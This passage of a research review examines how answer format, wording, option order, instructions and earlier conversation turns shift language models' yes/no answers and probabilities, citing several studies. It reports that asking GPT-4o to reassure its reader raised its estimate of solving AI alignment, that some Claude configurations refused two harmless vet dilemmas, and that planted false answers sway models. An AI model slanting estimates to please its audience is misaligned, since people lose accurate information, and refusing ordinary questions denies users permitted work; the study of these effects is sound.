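Rajput and colleagues then asked a separate yes/no question about each option. This nearly eliminated the problem, and no addition to the list produced a typical shift above 0.02. They could send all the questions in one request because unrelated questions did not affect one another.

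The yes-probability questions were more stable than the option list but less accurate. The option with the highest yes-probability was correct for 78.5% of the texts, compared with 85.4% for the option list. These figures count a tie for first place as correct if it includes the right answer. Under the preregistered rule, which divides the credit among tied options, the difference was 8.7 points.

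One plausible reason is that a list helps the model distinguish similar labels. If two banking labels both fit a message fairly well, the model can give both a high probability when it is asked about each separately, whereas with a list it has to judge which fits better. The experiment didn't test this explanation. It measured whether the yes-probabilities were stable, which doesn't show that they were calibrated.

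Rajput and colleagues ran smaller tests on two other systems. Kev-4B, which scores each option separately before rescaling, had typical shifts of 0.01 to 0.03. Qwen3.5-4B-Base, an ordinary language model that had the whole list in its prompt, had shifts of 0.70 to 1.10. Option-list probabilities from ordinary language models may depend on the list even more than Jev's do, but this comparison used only one small model without post-training.

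### Restating the same rule

Sharma and colleagues tested whether decision models give the same answer when a rule is reworded without changing its meaning. They generated 500 support tickets and asked for a priority from 0 to 4 for each. The rule in the question was to start with 0, 1 or 2 for the urgency of the issue, then add 1 if the customer is angry and 1 if the customer has a gold or enterprise account, up to a maximum of 4. The ticket and the rule always determined the correct answer.

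Jev was one of the models most sensitive to wording. Its accuracy ranged from 0.708 to 0.946, a difference of 24 points, across the original wording and five paraphrases. Its median accuracy of 0.874 was still the highest of any model tested without extra training on such tickets. Gemma 4 31B, an ordinary language model restricted to the listed answers, varied by only 7 points but had a lower median of 0.670.

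This was a rating question with a multi-step rule, and Jev was much steadier on simpler questions. Its accuracy on whether an email was phishing stayed between 98.4% and 99.8% across paraphrases. Accuracy varied more when the question was reversed. Jev was right 99% of the time when asked whether the email was legitimate and "NOT" an attack, but 76% of the time when asked "Is it safe to treat this message as genuine?"

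The second wording may not be an exact opposite. Someone can think an email is probably genuine but still consider it unsafe to treat as genuine, because a mistake could do serious harm. An evaluator who uses a paraphrase to test a negation pair needs to check that only the polarity has changed.

The phishing question also shows that a small error in a yes-probability can matter. Suppose missing an attack is 20 times as bad as a false alarm. Flagging an email is then worthwhile when the probability of an attack is above 1/21, or 4.8%. With a cutoff of 0.5, Jev's answers were almost always right, but it gave most legitimate emails a probability above 4.8%. The lower threshold would have flagged 498 of the 500 emails, about half of which were legitimate.

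### When the answer stays the same but the probability moves

Other influences can change Jev's probabilities without changing its answer. In *Are AI Decision Models Biased?*, Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues (2026) gave Jev well-known tests of human judgment and edited versions of them. They used option lists and rating questions, so their results don't directly measure yes-probabilities.

One test offered a choice between a certain outcome and a gamble with the same expected value. Jev chose the certain outcome in nearly every run, whether the prompt described the outcomes as gains or losses, so its choices alone don't show that the wording changed the probability it gave the gamble. Describing the outcomes as losses raised that probability by an average of 34 points in the original scenario and lowered it by 11 points in the edited scenario.

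Irrelevant numbers had a smaller effect. The researchers described a shoplifting case and mentioned the result of rolling two dice before asking for a sentence between 3 and 9 months. The average sentence implied by Jev's ratings was 6.34 months when the dice added up to 2 and 6.81 months when they added up to 12.

In another test, Jev had to decide whether a person was more likely to have a certain occupation, or to have that occupation and also belong to an activist group. The second can't be more probable than the first. Jev was right in all 500 runs of the original test and wrong in all 500 runs of an edited version, where its average confidence in the wrong answer was about 95%. That figure measures how sure Jev was about the comparison, not how probable it considered either statement. Across 30 further scenarios, Jev was wrong 54% of the time.

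The ten linked questions also test whether yes-probabilities are consistent with each other. If the label is neutral, it can't be entailment, so "the label is neutral" should never have a higher probability than "the label is not entailment". Li and colleagues found that Jev's probabilities broke rules of this kind by more than 0.05 in 8.4% of checks, and those from Qwen's answer tokens did so in 14.5%. These tasks were very different from the activist scenarios, so the rates don't show that yes/no questions would have prevented the errors there.

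### Open-weight decision models

TypeSafe runs Jev as a closed service, so outsiders can't examine how it calculates its probabilities. *Beveridge* (Jothi, 2026) describes a family of decision models with published weights. The larger document model, Beveridge-Pro-C, is adapted from the language model Gemma 4 26B-A4B. It turns a yes/no question into the two options "A. yes" and "B. no" and rescales the probabilities of the two letters to sum to one. For option lists, it does the same calculation with more letters. The model rescales each question separately, so if three exclusive labels are asked as three yes/no questions, their yes-probabilities may not sum to one.

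The smaller Beveridge-Large-C, with 0.4 billion parameters, handles the formats differently. For yes/no questions, it can combine its own estimate with exact comparisons made by a rule-based program, such as whether an invoice exceeds a limit. In Jothi's example, the model's own probability of "yes" is 0.599. If the program finds that the answer is yes, the estimate based on that fact is 0.917. With a weight of 0.8 on the fact, the final probability is:

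0.2 × 0.599 + 0.8 × 0.917 = 0.853

Option-list questions use the program's results differently from yes-probability questions, so the two formats could give different probabilities even if the model read the document the same way for both.

Jothi compared the Beveridge models with Jev and five ordinary language models on 10,238 questions. The table shows overall accuracy and the share of answers a system could accept automatically, starting with the most confident, while keeping at least 95% of the accepted answers correct:

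| Model | Accuracy | Share accepted at 95% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Beveridge-Large-C | 87.0% | 76% |
| Beveridge-Pro-C | 86.0% | 69% |
| Jev | 81.1% | 59% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 82.2% | 0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 81.4% | 0% |

The three other language models also scored 0%, but this doesn't mean their confidence was useless. Each gave its highest stated probability to a large group of its answers, between 23% and 67% depending on the model. The test required a system to accept all answers with equal confidence together, and fewer than 95% of the answers in each of these groups were correct. At a target of 90%, Gemma could accept 71% of its answers and gpt-oss-120b 74%, close to Jev's 77%.

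The results probably favour the Beveridge models, because more than half of the questions came from Jothi's own generated benchmark and the training data included other documents from Jothi's generators. Jev did better than Beveridge-Large-C on several public tests, including one on banking requests, where it scored 79.2% against 63.6%.

Beveridge-Large-C's calibration also varied by task. Its calibration error was 0.029 on Jothi's benchmark but 0.170 on a public set of typed decisions, where its confidence was too low. Shuffling the options changed 3.4% of its answers, although Jothi's design goals included answers that don't depend on option order.

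## Finding out which part of the question moved the answer

Rewording a yes/no question usually changes several things at once, so a changed answer doesn't show which of them mattered. Researchers have developed ways to separate these causes mainly by using moral dilemmas, where the model is asked whether it approves of an action, not how likely an event is. Much of the method also works for factual questions and forecasts, but the effects may differ in size.

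### Saying "no" to both questions

404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* gives an example in which you are on an important call and your roommate is having a serious problem. The question can be worded as "Do you leave the meeting to help?" or "Do you stay in the meeting rather than help?" Answering "no" to both is contradictory, because you must either leave or stay.

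In *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) gave the same dilemmas to language models and to people, and found that most of the models were biased towards "no" but people were not. One of their four studies used everyday conflicts adapted from a Reddit forum. According to 404 Media, the gap between "yes" and "no" wordings averaged 4.6 percentage points for people and ranged from 9.8 to 33.7 points for the four models. An earlier version of the paper, *Large Language Models Amplify Human Biases in Moral Decision-Making*, listed GPT-4o as an exception to the bias.

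Cheung and colleagues looked for the source of the bias by comparing models with and without fine-tuning (further training on selected examples). Dolan (2025) reports in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* that the chat version of Llama 3.1 had a strong bias towards "no". The version without fine-tuning did not, and neither did one fine-tuned on data from psychology experiments. This suggests that chat training caused the bias, but the evidence covers only one model family. On factual questions, Bhatt and Ivanova found that post-training usually reduced a model's lean towards one answer.

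Cheung and colleagues also found that models favoured inaction more strongly than people did. This preference, called omission bias, is easy to confuse with a bias towards "no". *OMIT the Action* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026) measures it with pairs of scenarios. In one pair, you and a friend find a badly injured deer. In the first version, the friend is waiting for your instruction, and the question is whether you will have the friend kill the deer to end its suffering. In the second, the friend will kill the deer unless you intervene, and the question is whether you will stop the friend.

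Saying "no" leaves the deer alive in one version and dead in the other, so Lee and colleagues count answering "no" to both as omission bias. Across 218 pairs, the rate ranged from 6% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 55% for Gemma 3 12B. However, "no" always means doing nothing, so a model with no preference for inaction could get the same rate by favouring the word "no".

### What a flipped question leaves open

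Suppose a model answers "no" to both "Do you approve of this action? Answer yes or no" and "Do you oppose this action? Answer yes or no". It might tend to reject whatever a question proposes, favour the word "no", as Braun concluded from legal questions, or favour the option printed last. The answers to these two prompts don't show which explanation is right, because in both prompts the answer that rejects the proposal is the word "no" and is printed last.

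Huang's *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) separates them with a crossed design, which combines every version of one feature with every version of the others. The simplest form has four prompts:

| Question | Instruction | Answer that favours the action | Position of that answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do you approve? | yes or no | yes | first |
| Do you oppose? | yes or no | no | last |
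| Do you approve? | no or yes | yes | last |
| Do you oppose? | no or yes | no | first |

For each order, let *p*₊ be the share of replies that favour the action when "yes" favours it, and *p*₋ the share that favour it when "no" does. Two quantities summarise the pair:

stance: *z* = *p*₊ + *p*₋ − 1

bias: *b* = *p*₊ − *p*₋

Stance and bias both run from −1 to 1. If a model says "no" to both questions 90% of the time, *p*₊ is 0.1 and *p*₋ is 0.9, so its stance is 0 and its bias is −0.8. A consistent model that supports the action in 90% of its replies to each question has a stance of 0.8 and a bias of 0.

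Comparing the two orders then separates position from the rest. With reasoning off, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a bias of −0.908 when the prompt said "yes or no". Huang's results imply a bias of −0.484 when it said "no or yes". The average is the part that stays with the word, and half the difference is the part that depends on position:

word: (−0.908 − 0.484) / 2 = −0.696

position: (−0.908 + 0.484) / 2 = −0.212

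The negative position effect means that the model gave an answer a higher probability when it was printed last. This increased the bias towards "no" when "no" came last and reduced it when "no" came first. An evaluator who used only the order "yes or no" would have attributed both effects to the word "no".

### Replacing yes and no with letters

The word effect still combines two possible causes, because "no" is both a word and a negative verdict. To separate them, Huang told models to answer "A" for yes and "B" for no in some prompts, and swapped the letters in others. The two letter assignments, two orders and two questions make eight prompts. Each letter and each position means "yes" in half of them, so averaging cancels any preference for a letter or position. Any remaining tendency to give replies that mean "yes" is a preference for the affirmative verdict.

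The study used 20 dilemmas, 19 of them with the same text as in Cheung and colleagues' study. In many, an action that may produce a better outcome conflicts with a moral rule. Ten models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families answered in 23 configurations (combinations of model and reasoning setting), for a total of 1.35 million calls. The main analysis leaves out two dilemmas about a vet because several Claude configurations refused to answer them. The table gives results for seven configurations. Positive values in the last column mean a preference for the affirmative verdict.

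| Model (reasoning) | Bias with "yes or no" | Word effect | Position effect | Verdict preference with A/B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (off) | −0.91 | −0.70 | −0.21 | +0.04 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 (off) | −0.74 | −0.40 | −0.33 | +0.04 |
| Claude Opus 5 (off) | −0.32 | −0.23 | −0.09 | +0.05 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 (off) | +0.07 | +0.11 | −0.04 | +0.26 |
| GPT-5.4 mini (off) | +0.01 | +0.01 | 0.00 | +0.22 |
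| GPT-5.6 Luna (off) | −0.08 | −0.03 | −0.05 | +0.42 |
| Gemini 3 Flash (high) | −0.03 | −0.06 | +0.03 | −0.02 |

Sonnet 4.5's bias came almost entirely from the word and its position. With letters, it showed almost no preference for either verdict, although this result covers only the 11 dilemmas with complete sets of answers. With the digits 1 and 2, across all 18 dilemmas, it favored the negative verdict by −0.13, which is still small compared with −0.70.

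GPT-5.6 Luna had the opposite pattern. Its yes/no answers looked almost unbiased, but about 71% of its letter replies meant "yes" (a verdict preference of +0.42), even though half the questions asked about approval and half about opposition. An evaluator who swapped only the polarity and the order would have missed this preference.

A preference for the word "no" could have cancelled the preference for the affirmative verdict in Luna's yes/no answers. The evidence for this is mixed. When the labels were the Chinese words for yes and no, Luna's verdict preference was +0.36, but it had almost no preference for either word. The instruction to translate a verdict into a label may have created some of the verdict preference. The letter prompts also remove the words "yes" and "no" from the answer but not from the question.

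Letters can introduce their own bias. Sonnet 4.5 had a bias of 0.40 towards "B", which affects any single prompt that uses letters and disappears only when the evaluator averages over both meanings of the letters. In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Oh and Demberg (2025) found that changing "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" could alter models' moral judgments. They argue that earlier conclusions about those judgments don't hold because the way the options were presented had biased the results.

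### When the opposite question is worded differently

"Approve" and "oppose" are not exact opposites, so Huang checked whether the results depended on those words. In a second version of the test, each question was directly about one of the two courses of action, much like the questions about leaving or staying in the meeting. Three models answered this version with reasoning off.

Luna's preference for the affirmative verdict fell from +0.42 to +0.13, with a 95% interval that included zero. Its word effect went from almost zero to −0.29. The two Claude models' bias towards "no" grew from −0.74 to −0.94 for Haiku 4.5 and from −0.91 to −0.96 for Sonnet 4.5. The Claude models' bias therefore persisted when the wording changed, but Luna's large verdict preference may be specific to the approve/oppose questions.

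Random variation is unlikely to explain these changes. When Huang resent identical prompts to Luna 3 to 14 days later, only 85.6% of individual answers matched, but the average stance moved by 0.001.

### A separate measure of the model's view

A model that neither approves nor opposes the action can say "no" to both questions without making a mistake. Checking whether this is the reason requires a measure of the model's view that doesn't use yes/no answers. Huang asked models to rate how acceptable the action and the alternative each were, on scales such as 0 to 10. The difference between the two ratings, rescaled and averaged over 24 versions of the rating question, is the graded stance *θ* (theta). It is −1 if only the alternative is acceptable, 0 if both are equally acceptable and 1 if only the action is.

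The ratings also depended on the form of the question, but much less than the most biased yes/no answers did. The typical standard deviation of *θ* across versions was between 0.10 and 0.21, depending on the configuration. In the median configuration, random variation between repeated calls accounted for 9.8% of the variance across versions. Averaging over differently worded questions therefore removes more of the error than repeating the same rating question, which removes little.

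The largest factor was whether the question asked if the action was "acceptable", if it was "right" or if one "should" do it. This choice accounted for 45% of the variation due to form. Reversing the scale's direction accounted for about 20%, and changing its range accounted for only 2% to 3%.

Neutrality does not seem to explain Sonnet 4.5's "no" answers, although its ratings were close to undecided on all 18 dilemmas. GPT-5.4 mini's ratings were close to undecided on 17 of the 18, yet its word effect was only +0.01. The letter prompts give stronger evidence. If Sonnet 4.5's "no" answers had meant that it neither approved nor opposed, it should also have chosen the letter for "no" in both cases, but it showed almost no preference for the negative verdict there.

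### How a firm view hides a bias

A model can have a strong pull towards one answer and still show almost no bias on questions about which it has a firm view. Huang describes this with two parameters. Susceptibility, *m*, is how far the form of the question shifts the model's effective stance. The other parameter, *s*, determines how sharply the answers respond to that stance, and a smaller value means more decisive answers:

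*p*₊ = σ((*θ* + *m*)/*s*)

*p*₋ = σ((*θ* − *m*)/*s*)

Here σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^−*x*), which turns log-odds into a probability. A positive *m* is a pull towards "yes" and a negative *m* a pull towards "no". With *m* = 0.3 and *s* = 0.1, the formulas give:

| Graded stance *θ* | *p*₊ | *p*₋ | Bias *b* | Stance *z* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.953 | 0.047 | 0.91 | 0.00 |
| 0.2 | 0.993 | 0.269 | 0.72 | 0.26 |
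| 0.8 | 0.99998 | 0.993 | 0.007 | 0.99 |

The susceptibility is the same in every row. At *θ* = 0.2, the log-odds are (0.2 + 0.3)/0.1 = 5 for one question and (0.2 − 0.3)/0.1 = −1 for the other, so the model usually contradicts itself. At *θ* = 0.8, they are 11 and 5, which both give a probability close to 1. The model usually contradicts itself whenever *θ* lies between −0.3 and 0.3.

Averaging *p*₊ and *p*₋ gives the correct direction in this example but understates how strongly the model favours the action. At *θ* = 0.2, the average is 0.63, while a model with no susceptibility would favour the action with probability 0.88. Averaging the log-odds instead gives (5 − 1)/2 = 2, which converts back to 0.88. This method is exact only if the form shifts the log-odds by equal amounts in opposite directions.

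The pattern may also help explain a result from Lee and colleagues. They selected scenarios on which a model gave conflicting answers when it answered as a follower of different moral philosophies. The eight models they tested answered "no" to both versions of the question on an average of about 30% of the selected scenarios and 12% of a random sample of the others. If models are less decided on scenarios where the philosophies conflict, the same pull toward "no" would have a larger effect there.

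A bias near zero can therefore have several explanations. GPT-5.4 mini was undecided on almost every dilemma, so a strong pull towards either word would have been visible. Its estimated susceptibility to the words was −0.03, with a 95% interval from −0.12 to 0.09. Gemini 3 Flash was close to undecided on only three dilemmas, and the fitted model suggests that its firm views hid a pull towards "no" and a weaker pull towards the answer printed first. Claude Opus 5's answers at maximum reasoning effort were too decisive to reveal much about its susceptibility.

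Decisiveness also differs from temperature, since *s* ranged from 0.03 to 0.95 even though every call used temperature 1. This formula resembles the equation in the first section that relates a stated probability to a forced choice. Here the slope is 1/*s*, and the form of the question shifts the log-odds up or down by *m*/*s*.

Huang tested the formula by using Haiku 4.5's estimated parameters to predict its answers to ten new dilemmas. The formula predicted a word effect of −0.44 and a position effect of −0.37, and the observed effects were −0.49 and −0.32. Its predictions for individual dilemmas were poor, with correlations of 0.20 for the word effect and 0.39 for the position effect. Assuming that the average position effect would stay the same worked better than the formula. The parameters help explain why a bias appears on some questions and not others, but they aren't reliable enough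 to correct a single answer.

### What reasoning changes

Reasoning reduced the largest biases. Sonnet 4.5's bias in the yes/no format shrank from −0.91 to −0.22, Haiku 4.5's from −0.74 to −0.42 and Opus 5's from −0.32 to −0.04. But in Claude Sonnet 4.6, reasoning at maximum effort reduced only the position effect, from −0.13 to −0.02. The word effect was nearly unchanged, at −0.15 before and −0.16 after.

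More reasoning didn't always help. GPT-5.4 mini's bias was +0.01 with reasoning off, +0.19 at low effort and +0.11 at high effort. For Luna, the yes/no bias stayed between −0.07 and −0.09 at all three settings, but the verdict preference measured with letters fell from +0.42 to +0.32 and then +0.22. An evaluator who looked only at Luna's yes/no results would have concluded that reasoning had no effect.

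The reasoning setting also doesn't show how much a model reasoned. At low effort, Sonnet 4.6 produced no reasoning tokens on 96.5% of calls and Sonnet 5 produced none on 99.1%. When Huang allowed Sonnet 4.6 up to 8,000 reasoning tokens, it used a median of seven. The "reasoning off" and "reasoning on" conditions can therefore be nearly identical, so the evaluator should record the number of reasoning tokens as well as the setting.

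### Letting the model answer in its own words

Another way to avoid a bias towards particular words or letters is to remove them from the answer. Huang asked models what they would do and told them to name a single course of action in their own words, without using yes, no or a letter. A separate model then read each reply and recorded which course the first model had chosen, or that it had chosen neither.

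Classifying the replies could have introduced new errors, so two models from different families did it independently. Both classified 97.5% of the 23,035 replies as making a clear choice. They never assigned opposite choices to the same reply, and all 159 disagreements were about whether a reply had made a choice at all. Reversing the order of the options shown to a classifier, or changing their labels, never reversed the choice it assigned.

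Huang also read 120 of the hardest cases without seeing the classifiers' answers, and disagreed with one classifier about the direction of a single choice. Huang and the classifiers agreed less often on whether a reply counted as a choice at all, with agreement of 88% for one classifier and 78% for the other. A third category for unclear replies is useful because forcing every reply into "yes" or "no" would hide this uncertainty.

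The choices in free text broadly matched the graded ratings, with a median correlation of 0.87 across dilemmas. Their median correlation with the yes/no stance averaged over both polarities was also 0.87. This agreement suggests that the methods measure something in common, but these dilemmas have no correct answers to check them against. Free text also doesn't remove the influence of the story or of the question that introduces it.

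### Missing answers and changes over time

The way software reads replies can distort these comparisons. At maximum reasoning effort, Sonnet 4.6 often wrote its answer in bold with a full stop, and Huang's strict parser failed to recognise 2,400 of its 6,912 yes/no replies, though all but one of those were readable. The parser failed more often on dilemmas where the model was undecided, and bias is easiest to see in those dilemmas. Discarding such replies can therefore make a model look less biased than it is. In this case, a more lenient parser found the same direction for the effects.

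A model's answers can also change while its name stays the same. In a comparison of Sonnet 4.6's answers in June and August 2026, a measure of its order effect went from −0.18 to −0.09, while its bias between "approve" and "oppose" stayed at −0.27. Anthropic says the weights behind this model name are fixed but the surrounding software can change. The comparison was small, so the size of the change is uncertain, but the possibility of a change is still a reason to collect all versions of a question at the same time. If an evaluator asks every "approve" question in June and every "oppose" question in August, a change in the model could look like an effect of polarity.

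The smaller effects are also uncertain because the main analysis includes at most 18 dilemmas. Of the 276 estimates Huang reports, 139 have 95% intervals that exclude zero, compared with about 14 expected by chance. This is good evidence that the biases exist. But simulations suggest that the intervals contain the true value only about 90% of the time, so an estimate whose interval barely excludes zero is weak evidence.

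### Using the method for facts and forecasts

The crossed design works for any question that has an exact opposite. Suppose a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.60 for "Will it rain tomorrow?" and 0.25 for "Will it stay dry tomorrow?" The second answer implies a 0.75 probability of rain, so *p*₊ is 0.60 and *p*₋ is 0.75. The bias is −0.15, which is also the amount by which the two "yes" probabilities miss a sum of one:

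*b* = 0.60 + 0.25 − 1 = −0.15

*b* is therefore the coherence error of a negation pair, and its sign shows the direction of the error. For Li and colleagues' negation pairs, Qwen's average *b* was −0.26 with answer-token probabilities and +0.05 with stated ones. Repeating the forced-choice questions with the answer order reversed and then with letters would help show how much of the −0.26 comes from position, the word "no" or the negative verdict.

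But the questions have to be true opposites. If it might snow, "no" can be the correct answer to both weather questions, and *b* would then reflect the chance of snow as well as bias. "Will it rain?" and "Will there be no rain?" avoid this problem but introduce a negation, which can itself affect the answer.

The graded stance does not carry over, because *θ* measures acceptability. A *θ* of 0.2 doesn't mean a 60% chance of anything, and the estimates of *m* and *s* are tied to that scale. For factual questions, an answer key can replace *θ*. A set with equally many true and false statements shows whether the model says "yes" too often, and the crossed design helps to show why. For forecasts, an evaluator could compare the forced choice with a stated probability, but that number also depends on the form of the question. The evaluator can tell which of the two is better calibrated only by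 checking them against outcomes.

Free-text answers are useful for factual questions, where the evaluator mainly wants to know which answer the model gives. They are less useful for forecasts, because a model that assigns rain a 70% probability may write "I expect rain" every time.

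## Wording, instructions and earlier text around the question

A model computes its next token from the whole prompt, so the probability it gives can change with the surrounding text, even when the question and answer format stay the same. Some of these changes are justified, since a weather report should affect a forecast of rain, but an extra space before the question should not. Instructions and earlier answers are harder to judge, because they may contain information relevant to the question or only affect how the model replies.

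### Punctuation and layout

In 2023, Sclar, Choi and colleagues found that changing only the spacing, separators and capital letters in a prompt could change a model's accuracy by up to 76 percentage points. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) reviews this work along with a 2024 comparison in which format affected GPT-4 less than GPT-3.5 but still had an effect.

Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals*, varied only the character that separates the worked examples in a prompt. They tried 30 characters, such as commas and hash signs, on a broad multiple-choice exam. Scores with the best and worst characters differed by 18 to 29 points for three small open models and by 46 points for GPT-4o.

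Changing the separator character usually affects the score less than the extremes suggest. GPT-4o scored 78.6% with "@" and 33.0% with "?", but averaged 69.3% across all 30 characters, with a standard deviation of 8.8 points. Telling the open models which separator the prompt used made them more robust.

These figures measure accuracy and don't show how far a probability moves. *Mind the Gap* (2025) also measures calibration. A prompt can end right after "Answer:", so that the model produces the space and the option letter as a single token, or it can end with the space, so that the model produces only the letter, and the full text looks the same either way. When Llama 3.1 8B produced the space and letter together, its calibration error fell from 2.58 to 0.50 percentage points and its accuracy rose from 61.5% to 63.9%. The handling of the space had a larger effect than changing the option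 labels or their order.

The same problem can arise with "Yes" and "No". Adding up the probabilities of both spellings doesn't fully solve it, because a space at the end of the prompt changes the text the model reads before it answers. In *Proxy Compression for Language Modeling* (2026), a model with 7 billion parameters solved from 0% to 34% of programming problems, depending on which meaningless spaces, tabs and line breaks researchers added to the end of the problems.

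All the models in these tests except that research model date from 2024 or earlier, so the effects may be smaller on current models. Newer systems can still be sensitive to rewording that doesn't change the meaning, as Jev's answers to the restated priority rule showed.

### Instructions and personas

An instruction can change a model's forecasts without making them more accurate. Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*, tested this with 100 yes/no questions about events in late 2024, after the models' training data ended. The basic prompt asked for a probability between 0% and 100%. Another 37 prompts modified it, for example by telling the model to reason step by step or to start from how often similar events had happened.

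Four models answered at temperature 0. The table shows how far their forecasts were from 50% on average, and how each prompt changed the Brier score (lower is better). The models' average Brier scores ranged from 0.208 to 0.227.

| Prompt | Average distance from 50% (points) | Change in Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Basic prompt | 13.4 | – |
| Warning about anchoring | 11.9 | +0.001 |
| Number of times out of 100 similar cases | 15.2 | −0.014 |
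| Historical base rate first | 15.9 | −0.011 |
| "Superforecaster" persona | 17.1 | −0.001 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 17.2 | −0.011 |
| Propose, evaluate and select | 17.5 | +0.033 |
| Bayesian reasoning | 19.9 | +0.030 |

Only the last two prompts had a statistically significant effect in the main analysis, and both made the forecasts worse. More decisive forecasts are not necessarily better or worse. Step-by-step reasoning moved forecasts about as far from 50% as the "propose, evaluate and select" prompt did, but it did not harm accuracy.

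The persona prompt was an instruction to act as a superforecaster, a person with an exceptional forecasting record. It moved the model's forecasts closer to 0% or 100% but barely changed their accuracy.

The Brier score helps explain how this can happen. If a forecaster gives the probability *p* to events that happen at a rate *r*, the expected score is:

expected Brier score = (*p* − *r*)² + *r*(1 − *r*)

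Suppose a new instruction moves a forecast from 60% to 70%. If such events happen 65% of the time, both forecasts are five points off, so the instruction has not changed the expected score.

Scores on individual questions can also change a lot when the average barely moves. Asking the model to simulate a debate improved the average score by only 0.008 in a simple comparison, but the standard deviation of the changes was 0.147. Moving a forecast from 50% to 68% for an event that happens improves the score by about 0.147.

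The same simple comparison found small but significant improvements from three prompts, including those about base rates and similar cases. It treated about 390 forecasts as independent, although they all concerned the same 100 questions, so it probably overstated how certain these improvements were.

In a second study, Schoenegger and colleagues tested 18 longer prompts and added the reasoning models o1 and o1-mini. The average forecast on the same questions ranged from 38.4% with one prompt to 50% with another. The prompt with the 50% average asked for a series of conditional odds and made accuracy worse, and no prompt reliably improved accuracy.

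An automated search for prompts had more success with some models. Benjamin Wilson, an engineer at the forecasting platform Metaculus, had one model write and repeatedly revise prompts for another. The search tested 100 prompts on 112 questions, and Wilson then tested the best prompts on 230 other questions. All the prompts included recent news.

Wilson scored each forecast against the Metaculus community's forecast instead of waiting for the outcome. With *c* as the community's probability and *p* as the model's, the score is:

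score = 100 × [*c* × (log₂ *p* + 1) + (1 − *c*) × (log₂(1 − *p*) + 1)]

A forecast of 50% always scores 0, and the highest possible average on the test questions was 38.8. The table gives the results with 90% confidence intervals.

| Model | Original prompt | Better of the two new prompts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano | −6.4 ± 8.0 | 11.7 ± 4.9 |
| GPT-4.1 | 15.0 ± 6.3 | 21.5 ± 4.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 20.3 ± 3.9 | 18.1 ± 3.5 |

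The prompts that worked best for GPT-4.1 also helped GPT-4.1-nano and o4-mini. The clearest gain was for GPT-4.1-nano, which had originally scored below a constant forecast of 50%. With Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek-R1, however, these prompts did worse than the original prompt. An evaluator who changes models therefore can't assume that the same prompt will still work well.

This score measures agreement with the community, not accuracy. If the community gives 70% and the model gives 90%, the model scores about −10, even if the event happens. Part of the gain may therefore come from prompts that made the model forecast more like the community.

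### The stated audience

A prompt can also identify who will read the answer. In a small informal test, GPT-4o estimated the probability that researchers would solve AI alignment before 2040. The four versions of the prompt identified the reader as either a researcher or a policy-maker, with or without adding that the model was trying to reassure this reader. Each version was run only eight times.

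The request for reassurance raised the estimates by nearly 30% for both audiences, while the choice of audience made little difference. The test used 32 runs of one model on one question, so it is only an illustration. The result is unsurprising, because the request gives the model a goal that can conflict with accuracy. An evaluator who wants a probability should leave such goals out of the prompt.

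### Earlier answers in the conversation

A conversation usually includes the model's own earlier answers, and mistakes in them can affect its later answers. *Research Report: Incorrectness Cascades (Corrected)* describes a preregistered test with an early version of GPT-3.5. The prompt contained up to ten simple questions, such as whether apples are red or blue, each followed by a false answer that appeared to come from the model. GPT-3.5 then answered a new question.

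With no more than two false answers in the prompt, the model was almost always right. After that, its error rate rose steadily, reaching about 70% with ten false answers. This happened even with instructions to answer correctly. With instructions to be consistent with its previous answers, the model was wrong more than 90% of the time after four false answers. Describing the model as having an IQ of 100, 150, 200 or 1,000 did not significantly change the trend.

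*I Was Wrong, Simulator Theory Is Real* reports that a programming mistake ruined the first version of the experiment. The software labelled the false answers as "system" messages, which normally contain instructions, instead of "assistant" messages, which contain the model's replies. With the wrong label, the same answers had almost no effect, so the model was responding to the apparent source of the false statements as well as their content.

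The mistake also invalidated a follow-up with true/false questions, so the corrected result covers only choices between two words. In an earlier test, *Early Results: Do LLMs Complete False Equations with False Equations?* gave GPT-4 up to 1,024 false equations and then another equation to complete. At most 38 of 100 completions were wrong, however many false equations came first.

Newer models can also follow a false record of their own earlier answers. In *Pigeonholing*, Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro for a yes or no on 56 controversial claims. They first found each model's usual answer, then added the opposite view to the conversation.

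Fewer than 5% of replies went against the model's usual answer when no opposing view was added. The share rose to 18% when a user expressed the opposite view and to 28% when that view appeared as the model's own earlier reply. These were questions of opinion, so a changed reply was not necessarily wrong. On spatial reasoning problems with correct answers, planted mistakes lowered accuracy by an average of 37% when they appeared as the model's own and 39% when they came from the user.

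Repeating an answer in the prompt can also make a model look more certain than it should, because the model may give that answer every time by copying it. Nam and colleagues asked seven small open models difficult four-option science questions, 50 times each. They measured the spread of the answers with entropy, which is 0 if every answer is the same and 2 if all four options are equally common. For Gemma 2 9B, entropy fell from 0.86 to 0.20 when the prompt contained five copies of a wrong answer, and to 0 with ten. In a related test with ten copies, 99% of this model's wrong answers matched the planted one.

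It is unclear whether false statements mislead a model less on subjects where it is more accurate. In a news release titled *Generative AI succumbs to conversational misinformed pressure and argument*, the University of Arizona reports that seven older models were all more susceptible to false statements on obscure topics. But Nam and colleagues found only a weak relationship between a model's original accuracy on a question and its accuracy after seeing a wrong answer.

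### Separate and shared conversations

Since earlier answers affect later ones, an evaluator who asks several related questions has to decide whether to use a new conversation for each. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, compared the two approaches using questions about future events. They tested three rules of probability, with ten sets of questions for each:

- Two descriptions of the same event should get the same probability.
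- The probabilities that an event will and won't happen should sum to one.
- An event should be at least as likely as a narrower version of it. For example, an index can't be more likely to fall by 20% than by 10%.

With separate conversations, the models' answers broke the rules in more than half of the sets for almost every combination of model and rule. With a shared conversation, Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers broke them in three of the 30 sets and Gemma 4 31B's in one. The older Qwen2.5-32B also improved.

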